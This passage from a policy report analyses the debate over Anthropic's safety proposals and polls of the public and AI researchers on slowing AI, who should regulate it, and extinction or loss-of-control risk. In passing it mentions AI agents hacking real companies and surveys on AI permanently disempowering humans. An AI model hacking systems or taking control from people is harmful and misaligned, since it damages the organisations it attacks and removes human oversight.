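Mowshowitz criticizes the campaign for the opposite reason. He considers even Anthropic's standard of safety woefully inadequate, so persuading rivals to match it would achieve too little. He does agree with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stricter laws and that AI companies should remain liable for harm.

He has a practical objection to each of the first three parts of Amodei's proposed law. A developer could write a risk report that meets the requirements but reveals nothing. He cites Anthropic itself, which wrote one framework to comply with California's law while keeping a separate policy. The major developers already test their models before release, so compulsory tests add little unless somebody can act on a bad result. And evaluators can report only what the company lets them see.

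His complaint about tests without consequences applies more to the accord than to Amodei's law, which would let an agency stop a training run. The effect of that power would depend on the thresholds, which nobody has set.

Others think Mowshowitz's side underrates what Anthropic gave up. A reader of StanislavKrym's post replied that besides the delay, Anthropic had also moved a significant number of researchers out of capabilities work. Investors seem not to have minded, since Anthropic's shares rose that day, but index funds had to buy the stock for unrelated reasons, so the price is weak evidence of what the delay cost.

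The deeper disagreement is over whether careful companies can build very powerful AI safely. Amodei thinks they can, that the size of the risk depends on the choices people make, and that a complete halt would be neither feasible nor desirable. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei has not explained how Anthropic would find out in time.

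## What surveys show about who wants restraint and who is trusted to impose it

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, so anyone who forced developers to slow down could claim public support. But people who want a slowdown may not want Anthropic, Congress or the United Nations to impose it. Pollsters have asked far more often about the pace of AI than about who should limit it.

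### How many people want a slower pace

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Of those surveyed, 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent at about the right pace and 2 per cent too slowly, while 16 per cent weren't sure. Pew takes no side on AI policy, and a charitable trust provides most of its funding. In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported similar figures from The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago: 64 per cent said too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow.

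The two polls are a poor guide to whether the attack on Hugging Face, which happened between them, changed public opinion. The October poll's three answers account for almost everyone, whereas many of Pew's respondents weren't sure. Among those who gave Pew an opinion, 75 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly. Gallup (2026), which runs a regular survey with Bentley University, found that Americans' views of AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years.

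The wording of a poll question can affect the results more than events do. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* compares two American polls from 2023. In one, 49 per cent thought AI development was too fast. In the other, by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, 72 per cent preferred to slow it down. Support for slowing down is higher still when the slow option sounds sensible and the fast one reckless. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports an Axios and Harris poll in which 77 per cent said businesses should get AI right, even if that means slower progress, instead of rushing and risking mistakes.

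The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that organised a public call to ban superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. A majority opposed developing human-level AI until it is proven safe and controllable, according to its report *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). PulseAugur's *US adults favor strong AI regulation, pause on superhuman systems*, an AI-generated summary, puts that majority at 64 per cent. A similar share told Pew that AI was moving too quickly, although a ban is a much stronger measure. The phrase "proven safe" may have made the ban sound like an ordinary product test.

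CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that Americans would rather slow AI down than stop it. But most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. A law that slowed only American companies would give people who hold both views the slowdown they want, but make it harder for the United States to outpace China.

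### Who should set the rules

Most Americans want their government to do more to regulate AI, but most also doubt that it would regulate it effectively. In a self-funded poll in March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 74 per cent of adults thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. A month earlier, 67 per cent had told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). If both figures are right, at least 41 per cent of adults hold both views, because the two percentages add up to 141.

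Some of the public's distrust of government as a regulator of AI probably concerns whoever is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Yet Democrats are keener on regulation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026) describes a poll of 1,000 likely voters that the University of Georgia conducted for the newspaper in October. Nearly seven in ten, including 82 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans, thought the government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. Public acceptance of a federal enforcer might therefore change with each election, which is a problem for a measure meant to last decades.

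People also disagree about which part of government should act. Two polling firms, one Democratic and one Republican, surveyed 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 for Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Eight in ten preferred careful development to a rapid advance meant to stay ahead of countries like China. Asked who should oversee AI, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. In total, 61 per cent chose some part of government, but no single part drew more than 26 per cent.

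Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a campaign group's digest of polls, claims that voters trust states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. In the Fox poll, however, Congress and the president together drew 35 per cent and the states 26 per cent, so both supporters and opponents of state laws can cite a poll.

Surveys find that trust in companies is low. In Pew's February survey, 59 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports a poll of 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Only 8 per cent of Democrats, 9 per cent of independents and 18 per cent of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety". None of these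 pollsters asked whether one AI company should be able to stop another, but people who don't trust companies with their own safety would probably not want one of them to police the rest.

Independent experts seem to be the most popular choice. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, also found majorities for independent expert testing, as well as for government regulation, shared company rules and cooperation between countries. This support for independent oversight in general might fall if the question named METR or Accenture, because critics already dispute their independence from Anthropic.

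### An experiment in seven countries

Most of these polls don't make people choose between a safer rule and a rule-maker they prefer, but Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) did in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 adults in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random to measure how much each one changed people's choices.

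People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. Who wrote the rules and whether they were national or international each mattered only about a quarter as much. These averages understate people's preferences somewhat, because the two proposals in a pair shared any given feature about 43 per cent of the time. People must have chosen safety roughly 60 per cent of the time when the proposals differed in aim, but the government's version only about 53 per cent of the time when they differed in author.

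| Country | Safety or innovation? | Government or technology firms? | National or international? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
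| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

The MIRI draft relies on the United States and China to lead a worldwide coalition, but these are the only two countries where people didn't prefer international rules. Brazilians' slight preference for firms is also a warning against assuming that everyone shares the American distrust of technology companies. (Chinese respondents may have hesitated to criticise their government, even in an online survey.)

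Another result could reassure an enforcer. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of a 1-to-7 scale on average, so people may care more about having rules than about who writes them. But Lundgren and Tallberg asked who should develop a regulation, not who should enforce it. They didn't offer a rival company or a foreign coalition as a choice, and they asked about working under AI at the office, which is very different from training a frontier model.

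They also didn't vary whether other countries would be bound, which matters a lot to people worried about China. Ordinary polls suggest that many Americans would accept limits anyway. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a February poll of 1,741 registered voters, found that they consistently chose rules even if America might lose its lead. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites an AI Policy Institute survey in which 65 per cent said American companies should pace development even if China didn't agree to. But to learn how much China's participation matters, a researcher would have to ask comparable groups about the same rule with and without China.

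The closest parallel is an experiment on climate policy. In a 2013 study, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to choose between imaginary climate agreements. Support rose when more countries took part and when an agreement included a small penalty for countries that missed their targets. It fell as the cost to households rose. If people think about AI in the same way, a rule that binds rivals should be more popular than one that doesn't, as long as it costs households little.

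### How reluctant researchers are

The largest recent survey of AI researchers is by AI Impacts, a small research organisation that has received money from donors concerned about AI risk. It collected the answers in December 2024, well before AI agents started hacking real companies, and published the results in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues, and analysed 1,580 of the replies. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Portfolio, summarises the main findings.

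The survey asked researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was about 18 per cent. A quarter of the researchers put the chance at 25 per cent or more. People often misquote this result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI described it as a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all", but the question also covered loss of power, so a researcher could give that answer while expecting everyone to survive under the control of machines.

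Despite fears of catastrophe, most researchers did not favour slower AI development. When AI Impacts asked them which pace of global development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose faster, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent slower. But 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety, so many evidently want more safety work without wanting AI development to slow down.

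These answers suggest that AI researchers are less reluctant to slow down than the field's conduct implies. Only about a third wanted to go faster, so an enforcer would not have to overrule the whole profession. Competition and investors may explain the speed of AI companies better than their researchers' opinions do, which fits the letter that more than 1,200 employees signed in July. But researchers who want a slower pace may not agree to be forced into one, and AI Impacts didn't ask about enforcement. The survey probably also underrepresents the researchers an enforcer would have to deal with, since those at frontier companies now publish less.

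Only about one in ten of the researchers invited replied. If, for example, a third of all researchers wanted to slow down and were twice as likely to reply as the others, they would make up half of the replies. The order and wording of questions also affect experts' answers. AI Impacts' respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the survey asked about automating every occupation, which sounds almost the same, the answer was 2098.

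Newer surveys are smaller. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and that nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the most advanced systems. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which apparently describes the same survey, says more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Both figures can be right if the 40 per cent excludes researchers who wanted to stop development altogether. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten points, so the survey can't establish that researchers have become more cautious since 2024.

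Expert estimates of catastrophic risk from AI still vary very widely. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Three mathematics professors put it between 60 and 80 per cent, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others thought the risk was low, and a third group said nobody knew enough to estimate it.

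*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about less extreme disasters, such as one that kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion. The experts thought that, with business as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing such a disaster within five years. With practical safety measures, the number fell to five. They assigned most responsibility for addressing the risks to AI developers and to bodies such as governments and regulators. Their answer supports making developers pay for precautions, but it doesn't give any developer authority over another.

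### Why signatures are not a survey

The organisers of an open letter choose its text and count only the people who sign it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes the Future of Life Institute's statement, whose signatories include Prince Harry, five Nobel laureates and two former national security officials. The list shows that a ban appeals to people who agree on little else, but not how many people support it.

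The employee letter has the same limitation. If 20,000 people could have signed it (an invented number), the 1,200 who did would be 6 per cent of them. The others may have disagreed with it, never seen it, or feared for their jobs. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies, whom it found through its own contacts and admits aren't representative. Such insiders can still be right, and some of them know things that a pollster couldn't learn from a random sample.

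### Opinions that cost nothing

Nearly all of these polls are American. In Russia, an online survey of 1,800 adults in November 2026 found that 59 per cent considered fears of losing control of AI justified, according to the detailed figures in Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026). But the question was about fear, and someone who fears AI may not want foreigners to regulate it.

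Many people's opinions about extinction also seem shallow. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults from October 2025, in which 53 per cent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, but 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. A year later, The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post in which only 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 73 per cent for hacking and 65 per cent for lost jobs. People who really expected AI to kill everyone would hardly worry more about jobs. If an enforcer cited extinction, much of its support might come from people who wanted protection from other harms.

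Pollsters also rarely ask people to give anything up. "Slower progress" sounds painless to someone who is happy with the chatbot she has, but a strict limit might delay a treatment she needs or make her employer less competitive. The Georgia poll came closer to a concrete restraint by asking about building more data centres for AI, which 61 per cent of voters opposed. Their main reasons were the environment, local quality of life, and water and electricity use. Many of them might not object to the same data centre in another state.
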